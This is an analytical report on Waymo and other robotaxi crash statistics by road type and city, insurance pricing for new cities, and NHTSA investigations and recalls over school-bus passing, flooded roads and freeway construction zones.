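The cars drive equally well in every row. Someone who lives on an unmarked, hilly street might read that robotaxis are 71% safer, but on that street they crash twice as often as the neighbors do.

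The problem might not show up in the fleet's own record. If the fleet drove 50 million miles, about the distance in the IIHS study, the 2% on hills would be one million miles. The fleet would have about 10 crashes there, against 5 for human drivers. The 95% interval for a count of 10 runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so even an analyst who had sorted the crashes by road type couldn't quite rule out the human rate. An analyst with only the total would see 59 crashes instead of the 50 expected from a fleet that had no trouble on hills, and chance alone can move a count of 50 by 14 in either direction.

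Operators also choose how their miles are split among road types. If the company in the example stoped sending cars down hilly streets, its crash rate would fall from 1.18 to 1.00, a 15% improvement, even though the cars drove no better. Waymo can keep its cars off particular road features, so outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement comes from better driving and how much from easier routes.

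### How much human risk varies

Human crash rates differ widely between places. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) summarizes two of the company's studies of human driving. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, the fatal-crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

The Federal Highway Administration has long put the crash rate on curves at about three times the rate on other stretches of highway, and the death rate per mile driven is about one and a half times as high on rural roads as on urban ones. The estimate for curves is based on old studies of highways, so it may not apply to winding city streets. Neither figure separates roads with lane markings from roads without them.

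Roads in the same category can differ greatly in risk. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) describes two freeway ramps in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 100 meters apart, where cars changing freeways cross paths at speed. More than 80 crashes happened there in ten years, and drivers brake hard at more than 70 times the average rate for California freeways.

Crash rates also vary by time of day. According to Awan, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times on weekends. About 1.5% of human miles fall in those hours, and Waymo's share is about four times as large. Assuming the rate in those hours is four times the average, people would crash about 14% more per mile if they drove the same share of their miles then as Waymo does. A benchmark that ignores the time of day therefore makes Waymo look worse than it should.

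Waymo compared its cars' crash rates over 127 million miles with human crash rates matched by place and hour. It reports lower rates than human drivers in every time window and 359 fewer injury crashes overall, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. This shows that the advantage isn't confined to quiet daytime trips, and a similar breakdown by road is needed. But matching makes the comparison fair only for the miles the cars drove, so roads they avoid don't count toward the result.

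### What robotaxi records contain by road type

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tallies the road types that companies entered on the federal crash form from 2021 to 2025. Of the reports that gave a road type, 1,977 (31.3%) were on highways, 108 (1.7%) on rural roads, and 3 on unpaved roads. The tally combines driverless cars with Level 2 systems, which people often use on highways, and the counts can't be converted to crash rates without mileage.

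#### Single-vehicle crashes

Optimists can point out that Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had 72.

This record can put an upper limit on the cars' crash rate on difficult roads if we assume a share of miles driven there. Suppose 2% of the miles, or 5.4 million, were on steep or winding streets and, in the worst case, both crashes happened there. The rate on those streets would be 0.37 per million miles. The human average for all the streets Waymo uses is 0.27, and if the human rate triples on curves, it would be about 0.8 on the winding ones. Waymo's rate would still be lower, though two crashes are too few to be sure. But if only 0.2% of the miles were on steep or winding streets, the worst case would be 3.7 per million, well above the human rate. The strength of the optimists' argument depends on the actual share, which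 Waymo hasn't published.

#### Head-on crashes

Unmarked and narrow streets also carry a risk of head-on crashes, where Waymo's advantage is much smaller. Waymo's figures through March 2026 list 8 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 11 expected from human drivers. Cars that crashed at the human rate would have 8 or fewer about a quarter of the time. The count includes crashes in which an oncoming driver crossed into the Waymo's path, so it may be a poor measure of the Waymo's own lane-keeping. But it suggests that a robotaxi can't do much about some collisions on roads without a clear center.

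#### Dawn and dusk

Robotaxis may also have hidden weaknesses in other conditions. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted cars with 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars in matched conditions. The automated and assisted cars did better in most situations, but their crashes were 5.25 times as likely at dawn and dusk and about twice as likely in turns. The study mixes Level 2 cars with robotaxis and relies on older data, so it is weak evidence about today's driverless Waymos. Waymo's time-of-day results suggest the opposite, although a time window several hours long could hide a problem that lasts 30 minutes around sunset.

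### Results from new cities

Waymo's expansion is the closest thing to a direct test of whether its results carry over. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) relays the company's view that its operating environment had "changed substantially" while its safety performance held up. The example Waymo gives is Atlanta, with its own road layouts and traffic patterns. The safety website gives these rates of injury crashes per million miles through March 2026:

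| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 million | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% lower |
| San Francisco | 67.1 million | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% lower |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% lower |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% lower |

Most of the variation in the last column comes from the human benchmark, which ranges from about 2 to more than 7, while Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.57 to 0.93. Waymo's usual rate of 0.6 to 0.9 is a better starting point than its average reduction of 82% for predicting how it will do in its next city. In a city where people crash as rarely as in Phoenix, that rate would mean a reduction of roughly 55% to 70%.

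San Francisco also provides the best public evidence on hills. Waymo's rate there is almost the same as its overall rate of 0.71, so the city's slopes don't seem to cause many injuries. But the figure covers flat streets too, and almost all of the city's streets are paved and mapped.

Atlanta's rate is based on only five crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.2 per million miles, though even the top of that range is a third of the human rate. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries there, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 over the same distance, and would have about a 30% chance of having none.

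The IIHS result for Austin, which sceptics have emphasised and Lewinsky put in the headline of *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, rested on two crashes. Austin's rate in the table is also no worse than San Francisco's, so the Austin results no longer support the claim that Waymo's performance gets much worse in a new city.

A better objection is that Waymo picks its cities and opens each one only after its own checks, so a city that went badly in testing would have no driverless miles to put in the table. The table also leaves out Dallas, Houston, Miami, Denver and other recent additions, because Waymo shows only places with enough miles for statistical comparison. That rule is sensible, but it hides the first months in a city, when unfamiliar roads should matter most.

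Early results in Los Angeles are hard to interpret. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in 2026 up to October 5. From 2023 to 2026, the company's rate fell from 57 crashes per million miles to under 6. This fall could reflect the system learning new streets, but the early figure may also be unreliable. It is nearly eight times the 7.4 reported crashes per million driverless miles in the IIHS data for 2021 to 2024, so it may include some test crashes without the matching miles, or be based on very few miles.

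### Freeways and snow

Waymo has had its most serious trouble on freeways, even though they have the clearest markings of any road and human drivers have a lower fatal-crash rate on them than on city streets. The company began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, and later in Miami and Austin. By June 2026 its cars had driven into highway work zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). After a pause and a software fix, three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

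Even a crash rate for freeways wouldn't have revealed these failures, since Waymo says nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing in the US 101 work zones. The roads were familiar and well marked, but the cars failed when a crew closed them. A car that manages the roads that look hard to a human driver may therefore not manage the ones that look easier.

IIHS and Waymo both leave freeways out of their crash comparisons, so we don't know how freeways compare. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel, but those miles will not count toward its driverless record.

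No public results cover driving on snow. Waymo says the cities in its comparison get no significant snow, so neither its own figures nor those for human drivers include it. Data from Waymo's first winter of public service in Denver will take months to appear in the federal files, and longer to be enough to calculate a crash rate.

### Setting a price for a city with no record

Insurers face this question in a practical form, because they have to set a price before a fleet has any record in a city. Jang's pricing method, which blends a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities, uses this formula:

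estimate = Z × (city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (average rate), with Z = m / (m + K)

Here m is the miles driven in the city, and K depends on how much the cities differ from one another compared with the random variation within each. The weights Jang reports imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half of the estimate only after that many miles. Waymo drove fewer miles than that in each of the four cities during the study period, June 2025 to April 2026.

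| City | Crashes | Miles | Own rate per million | Weight (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These are all the crashes Waymo had to report, most of them minor, so they aren't comparable with the injury rates above.

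Austin's rate of 10.15 crashes per million miles is probably far too high, so it gives the sceptics little new support. Jang had to estimate each city's mileage, and divided the miles of the study period according to each city's share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. Waymo's driving in Austin was growing quickly, so the city's share of recent miles was much larger. Waymo's totals imply about 5 million miles there in the first three months of 2026. Even if the cars had driven at a steady pace through 2025, the total for the study period would be 12 to 13 million miles instead of Jang's 7.3 million. The crash rate would then be about 6 per million miles, close to the four-city average.

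#### Borrowing from similar cities

For a city with no record, Z is zero and the formula gives only the average. Jang's fuller model gives more weight to cities that resemble the new one. It divides seven cities into cells about 460 meters across and describes each cell by its roads, intersections, population, land use and past crashes. A small neural network is then trained to place cells close together if human drivers have similar crash records in them. On the resulting similarity scale, where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix.

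The model forecasts 0.98 crashes per million miles for Denver, 1.18 for Boston and 0.68 for Miami. These forecasts are very uncertain, with a 95% range for Miami of 0.045 to 11.3. All three are also well below the lowest rate in the table, Phoenix's 2.90, which makes little sense when the model treats these cities as similar to those in the table.

The likely reason is that Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in almost all the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise the forecasts to roughly 6 for Denver, 7 for Boston and 4 for Miami, in line with the existing cities. An insurer that used the published forecasts would charge far too little.

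The model also leaves out snow and slope, though it includes rain and fog. Two of the three cities have cold winters, and the question for Denver is largely about snow. Jang acknowledges that the model may miss dangers specific to automated cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Jang tested whether the similarity scores improve crash predictions by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. A model that assumed the same crash rate in every city scored −133, where closer to zero is better. A model that let the rate vary by city scored −28, and adding the similarity scores gave −30, so they haven't yet improved the predictions. Jang estimates from simulations that reliably detecting a benefit, if there is one, would take about twelve cities. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas but publishes mileage for five.

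The model could give older software less weight, but the public data can't support that because about 99% of the crash records carry the same version label. The crash rates would also need converting to claim rates before anyone could set a premium, because Waymo's reported crashes are more than ten times as frequent as the liability claims against it (5.4 versus 0.43 per million miles).

### Data that would settle it

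The optimists have the stronger case for paved, mapped city streets, including hilly ones. Waymo's injury rate has stayed within a narrow range across five quite different cities, which would be surprising if its cars could only drive the streets they started on. The sceptics are right that this doesn't extend to roads the cars seldom or never use, and that only the operators know which roads those are. There isn't enough published mileage to settle the question for Tesla or Zoox.

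To settle the matter, operators would have to publish four things:

- miles by road type, with separate totals for streets without a center line, steep streets and sharp bends
- crashes sorted in the same way, which requires exact locations
- trips that the cars refused or rerouted, and requests for remote help, by road type
- the dates on which the operator closed or reopened a type of road to its cars

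Researchers would also need human crash rates for the same types of street, which would be the hardest data to get because traffic counts on small residential streets are sparse.

Much of the other data needed already exists. Waymo publishes its miles by location, and anyone could combine them with public maps of slope and curvature, much as Jang did with road layouts. Waymo's own maps record the lane lines on the streets it serves. The main gap is exact crash locations. Teoh also told Lewinsky that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion", partly because people have to read every crash report.

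A large fleet can cover the distances required. Suppose human drivers have 5 police-reportable crashes per million miles on unmarked hilly streets, as in the example at the start. If robotaxis had half that rate, about 2.5 million miles on such streets would usually be enough to show it. If 2% of Waymo's driving is on these streets, its cars have already driven twice that distance there. Showing an improvement of only 20% would take about 25 million miles on these streets. At the same 2% share, that means more than 1.2 billion miles of driving overall, or over six years at Waymo's spring pace.

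Tesla had driven nearly two million driverless miles by the end of September. If the same 2% of them were on such streets, that would be only about 40,000 miles, a distance a human driver would cover without a police-reportable crash about four times out of five.

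## How observations lead to investigations and recalls

NHTSA can act on a single video if it shows a fault that every car in a fleet may share. It can demand the company's records and press for a recall, even if the car hit nothing and the fleet's crash rate is unknown.

### The steps from a report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for signs of faults in complaints from the public, companies' crash reports and the news. Its staff can begin by asking a company what happened, as they did with Tesla about the videos of its Austin launch. The agency doesn't have to publish such questions or the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla changed anything as a result.

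If the staff are still concerned, the process becomes formal and leaves a public record:

1. In a *preliminary evaluation*, investigators publish a short summary of the problem, what prompted them to look, and roughly how many vehicles it may affect. They can then send an *information request*, which the company has to answer. When NHTSA sent one to Waymo in December 2025, it warned of daily penalties for failing to respond fully.
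2. An *engineering analysis* is a deeper technical study. Investigators often don't need one, because the company acts first.
3. In a *recall*, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and explains how it will fix it. Companies usually file before NHTSA orders them to, so they call the recall voluntary. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and can update their software remotely, so they may never leave the road.
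4. In a *recall query*, NHTSA checks whether the fix was good enough. This can lead to a new or wider recall.

Opening a preliminary evaluation doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect, and opening a recall query doesn't mean it has found the recall's fix inadequate.

A crash can prompt an investigation much faster than a traffic violation. NHTSA opened *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) five days after the collision in Santa Monica, and the file lists a company crash report as the prompt. When a Waymo drove around a school bus in Atlanta, no company had to report it, and NHTSA opened an investigation 25 days later because of a news story.

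### Waymo and stopped school buses

#### What the cameras recorded

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street on its right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to where students were getting off. It turned left and drove past the whole left side of the bus, including the stop arm.

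According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign weren't visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. A bus's stop arm is on its left side, so the car may well not have detected it from the right. That doesn't explain why the car kept going after it rounded the front of the bus.

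NHTSA had only this one incident on file when it opened the investigation on October 17, but it reasoned that others were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Austin's school district was well placed to look for illegal passes because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The system sends footage of possible violations to the camera company, BusPatrol, whose staff filter it. District police review the remaining footage and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a driverless Waymo is Waymo.

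Bus drivers in Austin had not reported any of the Waymos that passed their buses. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, says it reviewed its footage only because of the Atlanta incident (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The review found 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14 (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). Atlanta's school system counted six from May to November 11, with no injuries, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

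In one Austin recording, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD's lawyers described the recording in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), and demanded that the company stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

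#### The fault and the recall

Four days after that letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had fixed the software and, if so, whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a recall on December 2, and the company filed it on December 10.

Waymo explains the cause in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the road. This cause could not have been identified from the videos, which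 show only the car stopping and then driving on.

The filing reported no collisions. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Its engineers found the cause in October, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17, before it decided to hold a recall. The recall put the fault on the public record and gave NHTSA a date from which to judge the fix, but it didn't change how any car drove.

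The fault can't account for every violation, because Atlanta's first case was in May and Austin's was in the first week of school in August, both before the faulty release was in wide use. Waymo's update also included what it called "other enhancements" around school buses, so it had probably found other weaknesses. Waymo said it believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

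#### After the fix

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. But the rollout began on November 5 and ended on November 17, and the last of the 19 violations was on November 14. The cars involved in some or all of those five violations may still have been running the old software, so the violations were weak evidence that the fix had failed.

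Better evidence came in the following weeks. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, bringing the total to 24. Federal investigators list another on January 14. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the fix and, allowing for school holidays, a little under one a week afterwards. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in five. But Waymo's mileage in the city was growing, so violations per mile probably fell by more.

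The January 12 case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo approached a stopped bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

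In this case the software correctly stopped the car, but a person then gave it the wrong answer, so a better rule for when to keep waiting might not have helped. Five human drivers also passed the same bus. News reports can get such details wrong. For example, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) wrongly places the Waymo behind the bus.

#### The query of November 2026

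On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos with the company's fifth-generation system. That is nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the fix on November 17, 2025.

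Waymo drove far more miles after the fix than while the faulty release was in wide use, so the fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. At two million miles a week, the fleet covered about 18 million miles in the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use. Between the end of the rollout and June 2026, it drove roughly 135 million. If NHTSA's count runs to June, violations per mile could have fallen by as much as 85% with about half of the incidents still occurring after the fix. Even that improvement might be inadequate, since the law requires a car to stop every time.

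The actual numbers would show which is closer to the truth, but NHTSA has marked them confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The public counts don't measure the same thing:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's school district (FOX 7 Austin) | Violations on video | 19 | August 19 to November 14, 2025 |
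| Austin's school district (FOX 7 Austin) | Violations on video | 24 | August 2025 to January 12, 2026 |
| Atlanta's schools (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution) | Violations on video | 6 | May to November 11, 2025 |
| Waymo (NHTSA) | Citations it linked to the recalled fault | 12 | September 25 to November 14, 2025 |
| NHTSA's query (Bot Mutiny) | Citations from Austin, listed as "other" incidents | 8 | Not given |

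Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time. A citation also requires that a camera filmed the car and that police reviewed the video, so some violations may have gone uncited. Austin's school district could use its own records to check the claim for Austin.

### Why crash statistics missed the fault

The Austin and Atlanta cameras recorded at least 25 violations by November 2025, and Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault. Even complete crash reports and mileage data would therefore not have revealed the fault. Waymo replied to the Austin parents that its cars had far fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers, but this comparison did not address the violations.

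Crashes at bus stops are too rare to reveal a fault like this one. NHTSA counts 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses in the ten years to 2023, or 3.6 a year. Austin's district alone now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Even if no other district had any, that would be about 1,900 for each death nationwide. A fleet could make this mistake for years before anyone was killed, and the crash data would show no sign of it until then.

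The bus cameras worked because they record violations by any vehicle, so the count doesn't depend on who is alarmed enough by driverless cars to report them. They also count violations by human drivers on the same streets, using the same definition of a violation.

Waymo's 24 violations are a large number, but they made up only about one in 290 of the more than 7,000 the district had issued. Pickford conceded that this might seem "a small drop in the bucket", but said that about 98% of vehicle owners who got a citation in the first semester didn't get another. The comparison is a little unfair, because Waymo owns several hundred cars in the city and most other owners have one or two. But his point about learning has some merit, because a driver who gets a ticket can be more careful the next day, while every Waymo was likely to repeat the mistake until the company changed the software.

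A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of times a car met a stopped bus. If Waymos made up fewer than one in 290 of the vehicles that met Austin's buses, their violation rate was higher than that of other traffic. The cameras don't count drivers who stop, but Waymo's own records may show how often its cars met a bus. NHTSA requested that number for each car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but no answer has been published.

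### Gates, floods and closed freeways

Other Waymo recalls began in different ways, and the starting point affected how quickly the company acted and what outsiders could learn.

#### Gates and chains

In 2024, NHTSA began investigating 22 incidents in which Waymo cars had hit gates, chains and other objects or appeared to disobey traffic signs and signals. It had learned of the incidents from companies' crash reports and public sources. The crash-reporting system worked as intended here because there were collisions to report. In 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after it had already updated their software to avoid such barriers.

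#### Flooded roads

A single event led to the May 2026 recall. On April 20, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Waymo doesn't say in the filing what happened to the car. The recall covered 3,791 cars and went back to March 2022, so the weakness had probably existed for four years.

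Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that might flood. It decided on a recall four days later and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall. The restrictions didn't prevent the failures that led Waymo to suspend service in Atlanta later in May.

#### Freeway construction zones

Thirteen freeway incidents led to Waymo's June 2026 recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognizing closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo says the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards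 on the freeway.

The second reason resembles the cause of the school bus violations. In both cases the car put a sensible rule, to keep out of the way or to avoid a hazard, ahead of a more important one, and better sensors wouldn't correct that.

Waymo updated all its driverless cars between June 16 and June 29 and added software that slows a car down if it may be in a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on June 25 and finished at the end of July. After the US 101 incidents in November, California barred Waymo from its freeways within days, while NHTSA took almost a year to open its query about the school bus fix. This may be partly because a state that issues permits can withdraw permission at once, while NHTSA has to build a case that a defect remains.

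The recall applied only to freeways, but four months before the Phoenix incidents, Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) had described videos of Waymos turning onto city streets closed for construction.

### What this process misses

No bus driver reported any of Austin's 19 violations. If trained adults who were watching traffic didn't report a driverless car passing their own bus, complaints from the public are unlikely to reveal more than a small share of what goes wrong. A second article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that not every school system has cameras, so there may have been more cases around Atlanta than anyone recorded.

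No camera records every car that passes along a steep, unmarked street, so if robotaxis there regularly drove a little too far over the middle of the road, an outsider would learn of it only from a crash or from a neighbor who filmed it.

Reports also depend on which vehicles attract attention. The same Atlanta article cites a state estimate that about 9,000 Georgia drivers illegally pass school buses every day, but it took only six Waymos doing so to make the news and prompt a federal investigation. Waymo's white Jaguars are covered in sensors and easy to recognize, while a driverless Tesla Model Y looks much like any other Model Y from across the street. Tesla could therefore have a similar problem and attract fewer complaints, at least where reports come from people rather than bus cameras.

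Public attention can still be useful if it leads someone to check systematically. The Atlanta video prompted Austin to search its archive, which provided a count that didn't depend on publicity. Without that count, NHTSA would have had a handful of clips and no way of knowing whether the incidents they showed were rare.

Outsiders have few ways to test a fix. In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and the company brought two cars for a four-hour session. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, so it may not have been a test of the fix. Such a test would have needed many trials. A car that wrongly passed one bus in 200 would have about a 78% chance of getting through 50 trials without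 a mistake.

The parking lot also lacked much of what caused trouble on the road. Nobody was waiting behind the cars, no other drivers were passing the bus, and a remote assistant in Michigan may not have been involved.

### Should companies have to report violations?

The federal crash-reporting order didn't require Waymo to report the school bus incidents. NHTSA acknowledged this in December 2025 when it separately asked the company for video of incidents that the order doesn't cover.

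The argument for routine reports of violations is that NHTSA got the evidence late and partly by luck. Waymo's own monitoring flagged a car passing a bus on September 22, without a citation, so the company could have reported it that month. Reports would also have shown whether violations continued after the fix, without the school district having to count them. Critics warned that NHTSA's 2025 cuts to crash reporting would make trends in malfunctions harder to detect, according to School Bus Fleet. Adding violations would expand an order that the government has been shrinking.

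The argument against requiring companies to report traffic violations, as with near misses, is that reporting takes work and investigators can demand records whenever they have a reason to. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the 2025 cuts to reporting requirements as a way to make reporting more efficient and the industry more competitive. Violations can also be harder to define than crashes. Waymo disputed whether its car in Atlanta could have seen the bus's signals, and a company might have to decide whether each rolling stop or wheel over a line was a violation.

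That objection is strong against a duty to report every violation, but much weaker against a duty to report a short list of them. NHTSA defined the behavior it was investigating in four lines, one of which was passing a bus while its stop arm is out. Reporting such violations would add little work, and almost none for a company that fixed the problem. At its rate in fall 2025, Austin would record about 55 Waymo violations in a school year. The same number in all 15 of Waymo's metropolitan areas would mean about 800 reports a year, compared with the roughly 5,400 that NHTSA already expects on automated cars.

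The power to demand records doesn't fully replace routine reports, because investigators first have to learn that there is something to ask about. In this case they learned of it from a video that happened to reach the news.

Blocked roads are harder to define than bus violations, because all cars stop at times, and a ten-second pause needs different treatment from a ten-minute obstruction. The Texas Department of Transportation suggested counting incidents in which someone has to come and move the car, which would avoid most of that difficulty. An operator knows when it has sent someone to move a car and can report it without admitting fault.
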